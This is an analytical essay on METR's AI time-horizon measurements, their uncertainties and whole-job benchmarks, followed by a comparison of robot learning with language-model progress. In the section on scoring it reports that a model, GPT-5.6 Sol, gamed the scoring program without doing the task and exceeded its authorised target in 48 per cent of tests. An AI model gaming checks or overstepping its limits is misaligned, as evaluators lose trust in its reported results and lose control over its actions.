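Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR estimates a horizon from such tasks. The current suite has 228 tasks. Typically about four software engineers are timed on each one, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers succeed in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4 hours. Each model then attempts the same task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the model took.

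The comparison between people and models isn't quite even. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's paper on the method, people could fail by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. The models had no time limit and could fail only by submitting a wrong answer.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

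Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and p is the model's chance of success. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 when success and failure are equally likely. A higher α means a more capable model, and β measures how quickly its chances fall with each doubling of task length. The 50 per cent horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is about 4 minutes for GPT-4.

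A horizon of 12 hours means that a model fails at about half of the 12-hour tasks in the suite. It doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it can do anything a programmer could do in less. In the discussion around Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, one writer points out that the usefulness of such a system depends on whether someone reviews its output. A developer who checks every result can keep the successes and throw away the rest, so a 50 per cent success rate is very useful, but a company that sends the output straight to customers needs between 95 and 99.9 per cent.

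### The gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons

METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, and comparing them with the 50 per cent horizons shows whether long tasks fail as the 100-step calculation predicts. If a model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its chance of success on a task of length t is e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. This chance falls to 80 per cent when t is 0.223/λ and to 50 per cent when t is 0.693/λ. The 80 per cent horizon should therefore be about 32 per cent of the 50 per cent horizon, whatever the failure rate.

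The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's original suite. Its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, about 9 per cent as long and far shorter than the 93 minutes a constant failure rate would have given.

On METR's curve, these two figures imply that each doubling of task length cut Opus 4.5's odds of success by only a third. Its success rate would have been about 60 per cent on tasks of 2 hours 24 minutes and 40 per cent on tasks of 9 hours 38 minutes, where a constant failure rate predicts 25 per cent. So the model did worse than predicted on short tasks and better on long ones.

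The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ a great deal. Some short tasks require a skill the model lacks, and some long ones consist of routine work that it rarely gets wrong. For instance, if 16 per cent of tasks at every length were beyond the model, and it had a constant failure rate on the rest, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 9 per cent of its 50 per cent horizon. In that case, the model would fail short tasks mostly because it lacked the necessary skills, rather than because errors built up as it worked. Making it more careful at each step would lengthen both horizons in the same proportion, so the ratio between them would not change until the model learned the missing skills.

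Other explanations remain possible. Errors in the human times would flatten the curve, because some tasks labelled as short would really be long. Agents may also fail less often per minute once they are well into a job. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were about equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones. Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon falls just inside that range, where a slight change in the fitted curve could move the horizon a lot.

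The gap also seems to have narrowed since. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours, and Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives a 50 per cent horizon of roughly 16 hours. The first is about a quarter of the second, not far from the 32 per cent expected under a constant failure rate. METR changed its task suite in between and cautions that measurements near 16 hours are noisy, so this may not reflect a real change in how models fail.

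### The latest horizons and how far to trust them

Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who took it from a report by The Information about an update that METR published in November.

| Model | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
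| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | roughly 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about a working week |

Faisal gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase every year.

The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes.

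The human times get less reliable as the tasks get longer. For 29 per cent of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that METR timed very few people, drawn from its staff's professional circles.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much this matters. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the people METR timed were, as a group, faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error that scales every horizon equally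 doesn't change their growth rate. The growth rate could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler had no data to check for this.

Scoring is another source of doubt. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, depends on how one counts attempts in which the model cheated by satisfying the scoring program without doing the job. Counting these attempts as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures, though anyone who wanted the job done would surely call them failures. Sol seems to have been prone to this kind of behaviour. When OpenAI tested Sol on difficult or impossible tasks with the company's production safeguards off, it went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time.

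The horizons also apply only to the kinds of task in METR's suite. In METR's 2025 comparison of domains, Kwa and Cheng found much shorter horizons for work done through menus and buttons on a screen than for software. Nguyen and Fithian cite that comparison among the challenges to the measure's validity outside software.

### Tests built from whole jobs

Computer use has since improved a great deal. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), this benchmark has 108 professional tasks in a desktop environment, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) says the tasks are difficult because they are complete workflows that pass information between applications, use specialised software and start from the kind of files people have at work. The agent has to keep track of what it has already changed, and the scoring checks many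 details of the computer's final state.

Some of the tasks also require the agent to ask for information or permission from a user simulated by a language model. This tests whether the agent asks when it should, which most benchmarks don't test, but the simulated user has no manager and doesn't change its requests partway through.

The results can be reported as binary accuracy, which counts a task only if the agent gets full marks for it, or as partial accuracy, which is the average mark over all 108 tasks and so gives credit for unfinished work. An average of 72.6 per cent could come from an agent that completed about 78 tasks perfectly and made no progress on the other 30, which would make it a useful assistant for much of the work. It could also come from an agent that did about three-quarters of every task and finished none, which would leave somebody to find and fix a mistake in each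 one. Astra's 72.6 per cent is the share of tasks it can finish only if it is a binary score. If it is a partial score, the share could be much lower.

Astra took about 40 minutes a task on average, a figure OpenAI based on simulated delays. That is less than half the human median, though an average and a median aren't strictly comparable, and a quick attempt saves no time if it fails.

*OSWorld 2.0* lists Agents' Last Exam, the test of realistic office tasks, as one of the two benchmarks most similar to it, though OSWorld 2.0 puts more emphasis on operating the computer through its screen. Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, the workflow test, according to OpenAI's own figures, as listed by the AGI Society. These scores don't show whether Astra lost marks on individual steps or on connecting them, because neither comes with Astra's score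 on the same steps done separately. A benchmark that tested agents on each whole job and on its steps separately would show which was responsible.

All of these scores date from September. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model. He found it more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he still does most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's impression, but it suggests that a more intelligent model can be less useful.

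*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, comes closest to testing real employment. It uses projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and video. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. People compare it with what the freelancer delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5 per cent of the projects. Those agents are nearly a year older than Astra, so the figure is weak evidence of what current models can do. But models at the time already had horizons of a few hours on METR's software tasks, which shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ.

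### What a scoring program leaves out

The Remote Labor Index relies on people to judge the work because no program can tell whether a client would like an animation. METR scores all its tasks automatically and acknowledges that this affects which tasks it can use. Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real work. Automatic scoring requires answers in a fixed format, which leaves less room for open-ended tasks and for judgements about what is worth doing. The agents never have to cooperate or compete with other agents and seldom have to conserve a scarce resource, and few tasks carry a heavy penalty for a mistake.

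Software offers the clearest comparison between marking by tests and marking by people, because a change to a program can pass every test and still be unwelcome to the program's maintainers, who also care whether they will understand the code next year. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, because of poor code quality or breaches of the project's conventions. If that rate held generally, an agent that passed 80 per cent of the tests would produce acceptable work 40 per cent of the time. Maintainers also reject some human-written changes, so their strictness may explain part of the rejection rate.

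Human review isn't a perfect standard either. It is slow and expensive, and reviewers disagree. Tests can also reject good work, as OpenAI found when it examined the failures on SWE-bench Verified. For long jobs, a wrong answer key adds noise, while a test that ignores whether the next person can use the work fails to measure what lets single tasks join into a job.

A language model that marks the work may also misinterpret a request in the same way as the model that did the work, and so accept a wrong result. The experiments in *LongHorizon-Harness* used the same model to do the work, play the user and serve as part of the evaluator.

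In its November update, METR tried to measure some of what automatic scoring leaves out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks, based on reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

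Neither task is especially long. A person with the right background can grade a philosophical argument in a few minutes. The models must therefore struggle with the judgement the task requires, and a longer time horizon on checkable software tasks wouldn't obviously help with that.

### Whether rising horizons will close the gap

Those who expect the gap to close can point to past forecasts that proved too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast its author made early in 2026 for the end of that year, with a median time horizon of 24 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than 40. A month later, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. If the figure of a working week is right, the best models had reached the top of that range, about 40 hours, by November, although on a different task suite.

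Such growth is possible under the step arithmetic because halving the rate of lasting mistakes doubles the length of job an agent can complete, even if scores on short tasks barely move. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from a week to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues for short timelines from the current pace, but predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies are spending a sizeable part of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

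Naam thinks the trend describes little beyond benchmarks. He estimates the 80 per cent horizon at about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, using figures the companies have published and allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The benchmark trend predicts horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Some of this difference comes from how METR measures task length. METR times capable programmers who are new to the problem, and an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. A task that counts as two hours on METR's suite might therefore count as 12 minutes inside a company. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. Naam replies that the gap is far more than tenfold, which is true, but the adjustment could still remove most of it.

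A constant gap would also help the sceptics' case less than it seems to, because at the current doubling time a system 33 times worse at real work than at benchmarks would be only about 18 months behind. Naam accepts that exponential growth overcomes such differences, so he relies more on a second claim, that the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If performance on real work improves more slowly than performance on benchmarks, the gap will keep widening.

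Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for a growth rate, particularly since people may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust their agents. The same company's results on longer tasks look much better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that unaided success on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent between March and October. The two findings are compatible if tasks differ as the Opus 4.5 results suggested. An agent could get much better at sustaining work on long tasks but still fail a fifth of short ones for some other reason, in which case its 80 per cent horizon would hardly move.

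This suggests the two sides are partly measuring different things. The 50 per cent horizon mostly tracks how long an agent can keep going on work that suits it, while the 80 per cent horizon is more sensitive to the kinds of work that don't. An employer who wants to replace a whole job needs progress on the 80 per cent horizon, because almost every job includes both kinds of work.

The more radical view is that messy work isn't on the same scale at all. Lee describes messy work as work where tasks depend on other tasks and other people, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal shifts during the project, and colleagues may disagree at the end about whether the result is good. A longer version of the payments program has none of these features. There is also reason to expect slower progress on messy work. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding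 and mathematics because a program can check the answers, and that it is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR has also noticed that agents often beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder.

I find the stronger version of this view hard to accept, because messy jobs contain a lot of orderly work. A consultant who spends a week deciding what a client needs also spends several weeks on spreadsheets and slides. Agents could take over most of those hours without any progress on judgement. But a person would still be connecting the parts of the job, so this would not support the premise that a system which can do the parts can also connect them.

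That premise now has good support for software with checkable results. A model that could only do isolated steps would never have progressed from four-minute tasks to tasks many hours long, however well it did each step. For work that needs human review, the evidence is still mostly single measurements. METR's researchers found no useful designs among those the models produced in November, and we can't work out how fast models are improving from one result of zero. If the same researchers assess the next few models' designs by the same standard, the number they accept will start to show whether the models' judgement is improving along with their time horizons.

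## How robot progress compares with language-model progress

METR's software projects and the workflows in OSWorld 2.0 take place on a computer, so an agent could do every one of them and still be unable to clear a table. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang believe that the approach behind chatbots, training one large model on a great deal of data, will within a few years produce humanoid robots that can perform surgery, work in factories or serve as butlers. Their forecast depends on how closely a robot model resembles a language model and on whether comparable data exists to train it.

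### From an instruction to a movement

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a vision-language-action model (VLA) of the same name would turn an instruction to a kitchen robot, such as "put the plate on the stove", into movement. The company Physical Intelligence presented the model in April 2026.

The model receives the latest images from the robot's cameras, a compressed record of earlier images and the robot's current joint positions. A second model of the same design breaks the instruction into smaller ones, such as "pick up the plate". It chooses each one based on the camera images and the instructions it has already given. Since "pick up the plate" doesn't specify where to grip it, an image generator also produces pictures of how the scene should look a moment later, perhaps with the gripper closed on the plate's rim.

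All of this goes into the vision-language part, which has 4 billion parameters. Physical Intelligence adapted it from Gemma 3, an open Google model trained on text and images before it was used for robots. This part identifies which object is the plate and which is the stove.

A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, then produces the movement as a chunk, a short sequence of target positions for the joints or the gripper. It starts from random numbers and refines them in stages into a plausible movement. This method suits tasks with several good solutions. If half the people in the training data gripped plates on the left and half on the right, a model that learned the average would reach for the middle and miss the rim, while the action expert can settle on one side. The robot often carries out only the first part of a chunk before the model produces another from new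 images, so it can react if the plate slips.

Finally, a fast controller drives the motors towards the target positions. This is hardest on a humanoid, which falls over unless it keeps adjusting its balance. In an essay on how language models affect robotics, Amelia Michael (2026) explains that humanoids have separate motion-control models, which send commands to the joints hundreds to thousands of times a second.

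To train a VLA, developers adjust its parameters to maximise the average, over all their recordings, of

log π(a | o, C)

Here a is a recorded movement, o is what the cameras and joint sensors registered just before it, and C is the context, including the instruction. π is the probability the model gives to that movement. If a person steered the gripper to the rim of a plate, training makes the same movement more probable in similar situations. Language models learn from text in much the same way.

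A robot trained by imitation can copy clumsy movements as well as good ones. Ai and colleagues dealt with this by labelling each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The model could then learn from failures, and its operator could ask for a fast, top-quality attempt with no mistakes.

### Where the recordings come from

Developers could train language models on the trillions of words that people have written for other people to read. Nobody had a similar reason to record the motor commands that put a plate on a stove, so robotics companies have to produce most of their training data themselves.

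They mainly use teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, compares it to puppeteering, since folding the same towel again and again takes skill and patience. Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms, is more worried about what the recordings leave out. His *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* quotes a list of problems by his colleague Benjie Holson. The operator can't feel how hard the robot is pushing or what its fingers are touching, and can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. Holson guesses that the resulting movements are accurate to between 1 and 3 centimetres, which is precise enough for folding a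 towel but not for using a key.

Simulation is much faster, because a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once. It works well for teaching robots to fly, walk or do backflips, but badly for teaching them to handle objects, because friction depends on tiny details of a surface and soft materials change shape under pressure. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A grip that works in simulation can therefore fail on a real glass.

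Video is the most plentiful source of robot training data. Goldberg puts YouTube alone at about 35,000 years of video, including many people cooking and folding laundry. But a flat image doesn't give the exact position of each finger in three dimensions, and it contains no motor commands. Michael notes that companies using video generally combine it with teleoperation and further training on real robots.

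### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Someone reading only text at 250 words a minute, without sleeping, would read about 13 trillion words in that time. The largest set of robot recordings that Goldberg knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of data, which many robots working in parallel had taken just under a year to produce. At that rate, a robot data set the size of ChatGPT's would take another 100,000 years to produce.

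The result assumes that the rate of data collection stays constant, which it won't. If companies doubled the amount they collected every year, starting from one year of data, the total would pass 100,000 years in the 17th year. A fleet of 10,000 robots recording around the clock would collect that much in ten years. But as Goldberg says, the data also has to vary in its tasks, objects and surroundings. Amazon has already deployed more than a million robotic units in its warehouses, but even a million years of nearly identical warehouse movements would teach a model little about handling towels.

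The target is also doubtful. A VLA inherits its knowledge of plates and stoves from a language model, so it doesn't need to learn everything from robot data. An hour of robot footage also may not be equivalent to an hour of reading, because footage contains far more raw data but is much more repetitive. Michael observes that robotics has no established scaling laws, the formulas that predict how performance improves with more data. Without them, nobody can tell whether a capable general robot needs 100,000 years of recordings or 1,000.

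The best evidence that far less data can be useful comes from the Robot Olympics, Holson's name for a set of challenges that include spreading peanut butter, unlocking a door and washing a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company further trained its existing model on each task, usually with less than nine hours of new recordings. The robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average. The company gave the same training to an ordinary vision-language model that had not previously been trained on robot data, and that model succeeded at none of the tasks. Both results are the company's own. They support Goldberg's claim that robot data is essential, but they also suggest that recordings of one task reduce the number needed for the next.

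Goldberg accepts that large models will eventually produce general-purpose robots and disputes only how soon. For the next few years, he recommends combining learned models with conventional engineering so that robots can start useful work and collect data as they do it. His company, Ambi Robotics, has gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting parcels. At that rate, closing the gap would still take about 18,000 years, and all of the data concerns parcels. He hopes that such robots will move on to related tasks, as Ambi's have from sorting parcels to stacking them.

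### Fourteen tasks at different stages

Demonstration videos are a poor guide to robots' progress, because a company can film the one attempt that worked. In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) looked for evidence of reliability, speed, cost and transfer on 14 tasks. They ignored robots that followed a script or had a human operator, and judged each task by the robot that did it best.

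| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production use | Picking varied items in warehouses; underwater inspection |
| Pilot use | Delivering food; transporting a person through a building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting parcels on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
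| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Of all the tasks that involve handling objects, robots have had the most success with warehouse picking. Amazon's Vulcan arm moves anything from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are more than 99 per cent reliable, and possibly 99.9 per cent. But Vulcan calls for a person when it can't handle an item, and it works almost entirely in one place, in an area without people.

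Robots are less advanced at laundry because clothes vary more. A Physical Intelligence robot succeeded with 95 per cent of T-shirts and shorts but only 75 per cent of harder items such as jeans. It took about five times as long as a person on simple items and at least ten times as long on jeans. DYNA Robotics has done better with simpler laundry. One of its robots folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4 per cent, and another folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Nobody has yet put a robot to work on the full mixture of clothes in a household basket.

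Physical Intelligence's robot can turn a key in a lock, but it takes about five times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. They found no evidence that it could open any other lock.

The furniture task required a robot to assemble an IKEA model it had not trained on. The closest demonstration Rivière and Denain found came from Berkeley, where a robot held the planks of a simple shelf in position while a person did all the screwing. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

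Rivière and Denain conclude that transfer is the main bottleneck. A household robot has to cope with new pans, a different duvet and a moved sofa. Speed matters less, since a robot can work 20 hours a day and most people wouldn't mind if their laundry took all afternoon. The evidence for transfer was strongest in laundry and tidying, where Physical Intelligence's models had worked in homes and on items absent from their training. Nobody had tested transfer for most of the other household tasks.

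The tasks at the top of the table are also weaker evidence of generality than they appear. Purpose-built systems do most commercial robot work, while broad models are used on harder tasks, where they aren't yet reliable enough to sell. Vulcan is therefore evidence that machines can pick up many kinds of object, but not that a general robot model can.

### Results since February

Physical Intelligence claims progress on transfer with π0.7. Its most striking result came on a two-armed industrial robot for which the company had collected no laundry data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the model folded T-shirts on this robot with 80 per cent success, about the same as experienced operators steering the robot through the task for the first time. The company also says that this single model matches its older specialist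 models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes.

In another test, the model had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives a success rate of 5 per cent without guidance and 95 per cent when a person guided the robot through the steps. Ai and colleagues then used records of this coaching to train the part of the system that issues instructions, and the robot did the task alone. They did not need new recordings of someone teleoperating the arm through the task.

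It is debatable how new the air fryer task was. Physical Intelligence found only two of its own recordings in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some from a public data set that it described as quite different. The Decoder found that the public recordings showed a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the test. Physical Intelligence admits that it has so much training data that it can hardly be sure which tasks are new. Leaked answers cause the same difficulty for language benchmarks, although a robot that has practised with a bottle still has to grasp a different object when the test uses a sweet potato.

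Other companies have made larger claims on thinner evidence. In May, Genesis AI (2026) announced the first robot model with "human-level physical manipulation capabilities" and released a video of its robot cracking an egg with one hand, solving a Rubik's Cube and playing the piano. A video like this doesn't show how many attempts the robot needed. In October, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reported that a new model from Figure lets humanoids use their skills in unfamiliar homes and on unfamiliar objects. If independent tests confirm this, the model would address the bottleneck that Rivière and Denain identified.

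Evidence from outside the companies is scarcer and less favourable. Stanford University's annual AI Index found in April that robots still fail at about 88 per cent of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). The companies' own products also suggest that transfer remains incomplete. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October that other firms could use the company's latest models over the internet. Before using a model, customers upload recordings from their own robots so that the service can train it further, whereas most customers of a language model just type a request.

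### What a fair comparison would need

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also states that AI agents fail roughly one attempt in three. This figure and the robots' 88 per cent failure rate come from different tasks, so they don't show that robots are nearly three times as bad. If Stanford had chosen harder software problems and easier chores, the agents could have failed more often than the robots.

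Human working time, which METR already uses for software, looks like a better common unit, although it is a bad measure of physical difficulty. Turning a key takes a person two seconds but is hard for a robot, while Boston Dynamics sells a robot that unloads boxes from containers, a job that takes all day. In March, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for robot tasks longer than ten minutes. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, so ten minutes of robot time would be one to three and a half minutes of human time. The best agents manage software tasks that take people many hours.

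Comparing robots with each other avoids the problem of units. On RoboArena, volunteers run two robot models on the same task and judge which did better, and the results produce a rating like a chess player's. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, from the newsletter itcanthink, explains that this reduces the number of expensive trials and makes it harder to train for a fixed test. The method can still be manipulated. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, from the same newsletter, reports that some teams volunteered as judges and then often failed to complete the evaluations assigned to them. A rating also only ranks robots against each other, so the top-rated robot could still fail at most of its tasks.

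The T-shirt experiment suggests a better test. Physical Intelligence compared the model with people who steered the same robot, which separated the quality of the control from that of the hardware. If a skilled operator can't fold a shirt with a given pair of grippers, we learn little about the model when it fails too. In a fair test, outsiders would choose a wide range of tasks after the developers had finished training, allow no extra recordings, and score the model as a percentage of what a human operator achieves with the same machine. Testers could do the same for a language model by giving a person the same files, software and time. Both percentages would at least measure the same thing, the share of what a person could do with the equipment that the model can do without special preparation.

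### Whether robots face a stricter standard

Robots may look worse than language models partly because we expect them to be more reliable. In the 2023 forum dispute, the engineer who thought robot control was nearly solved argued that a real machine must work at least 99.9 per cent of the time, and often much more. He supposed, for illustration, that control systems were right 99.99 per cent of the time and needed to reach 99.99999 per cent, while chatbots impressed everyone by being right about 80 per cent of the time. In his view, people dismiss the more reliable technology because they take movement for granted but are amazed by conversation.

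A success rate that makes a chatbot popular would make a robot unsaleable, because a robot's mistakes are harder to ignore. Someone who asks a chatbot for five slogans can ignore a bad one. A robot that puts away 1,000 glasses a day with 99.9 per cent success still breaks about one a day, and nobody can ignore the broken glass.

Yet companies do tolerate robot mistakes that are easy to fix. Goldberg says that Ambi's machines drop a parcel a few times an hour and that people step in to help. The machines have handled 100 million parcels over 22 years of robot time, or about 520 an hour, so three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4 per cent. Customers accept that rate because a dropped parcel can usually be picked up.

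The engineer's argument about strict standards explains why a robot that folds shirts well is not yet in people's homes, but it doesn't explain the tasks at which robots mostly fail. Robots would fail those tasks even if they were judged as leniently as chatbots. At a pass mark of 80 per cent, folding T-shirts would pass and folding jeans would narrowly fail. The Robot Olympics tasks would fail on average, at 52 per cent, and the unguided air fryer task would fail badly, at 5 per cent. Assembling unfamiliar IKEA furniture would also fail, since Rivière and Denain found robots doing only parts of the job.

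His opponent had replied that no robot combined many skills in unfamiliar places, even at 80 per cent accuracy. That reply is weaker now than in 2023, because π0.7 is a single model that folds laundry, makes espresso and peels vegetables on several kinds of robot. But it still needs help to connect its skills. Exame reports that it couldn't make toast from a single command and needed step-by-step instructions.

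### Moravec's paradox and navigation

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or board games, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. The usual explanation is that evolution refined our ancestors' movements over hundreds of millions of years, while skills like algebra are very recent, and that we are least aware of our oldest skills and least able to program them.

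Navigation is a good test of this explanation because it is a physical skill that animals had long before any of them had hands. If a skill's evolutionary age made it hard for machines, navigation should be harder for them than folding a shirt.

Navigation is the most mature skill in Epoch's review. Wheeled robots deliver meals in parts of Japan, and small submarines inspect pipelines at depths of up to 300 metres. Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Rivière and Denain attribute this maturity to navigation's tolerance for error. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course as it crosses a room, but not as it reaches for a glass. A moving vehicle is also meant to avoid touching things, so it has no contact forces to control, and what it learns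 in simulation carries over better to the real world.

The same explanation applies to some odd cases within robotics. In *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, agreed at a conference that backflips are easier to program than climbing stairs. A robot doing a backflip mostly has to control its own body in the air, while a robot climbing stairs has to keep correcting its movements by sight as its surroundings change.

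Physical Intelligence attributes Moravec's paradox to missing data. People write down how to solve equations, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a pan, because everyone already knows how. This explanation fits navigation better than the evolutionary one does, since vehicles can collect useful recordings as they drive and can practise in simulation. It also implies that the paradox is temporary. If robots lag because data is scarce and physical contact leaves little room for error, more recordings and better simulators should help, whereas a skill's evolutionary age can't be changed.

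Brooks would say that this account overstates progress in navigation. Waymo's cars rely on remote staff who can tell them, for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. The company pulled its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, so even this forgiving task has taken almost 40 years to reach a few thousand cars in one city. He also knows of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its stairs, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He complains that the homes in videos of humanoid robots are film sets with wide, clear paths and nobody in them.

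Waymo also pays gig workers to close doors that passengers have left open, partly because its cars have no arms to close them. Still, this division of labour matches Epoch's findings fairly well.

### Dexterity without touch

Brooks is most sceptical about robot hands. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades, and he has predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

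Brooks thinks that companies are collecting the wrong data when they film people's hands. He bases this on the earlier successes of machine learning. Speech-to-text systems learned from sound that had first been processed with methods developed for telephone networks, where engineers had worked out which parts of a signal a listener needs. Image recognition and language models also began from formats that people had designed for human eyes and readers. We have nothing similar for touch, which nobody has learned to record, store and replay.

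A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. To show their importance, Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing, because most learn to go directly from sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

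Robot developers can cite the Robot Olympics in response. Brooks had used its tasks, which Holson devised, as examples of what today's methods couldn't do, and Physical Intelligence attempted them about three months later. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require force sensing, then learned that the robots had none. The two top-level tasks that the company didn't solve, hanging an inside-out shirt and peeling an orange, were physically impossible for its grippers, though the robot could attempt the orange with a metal tool.

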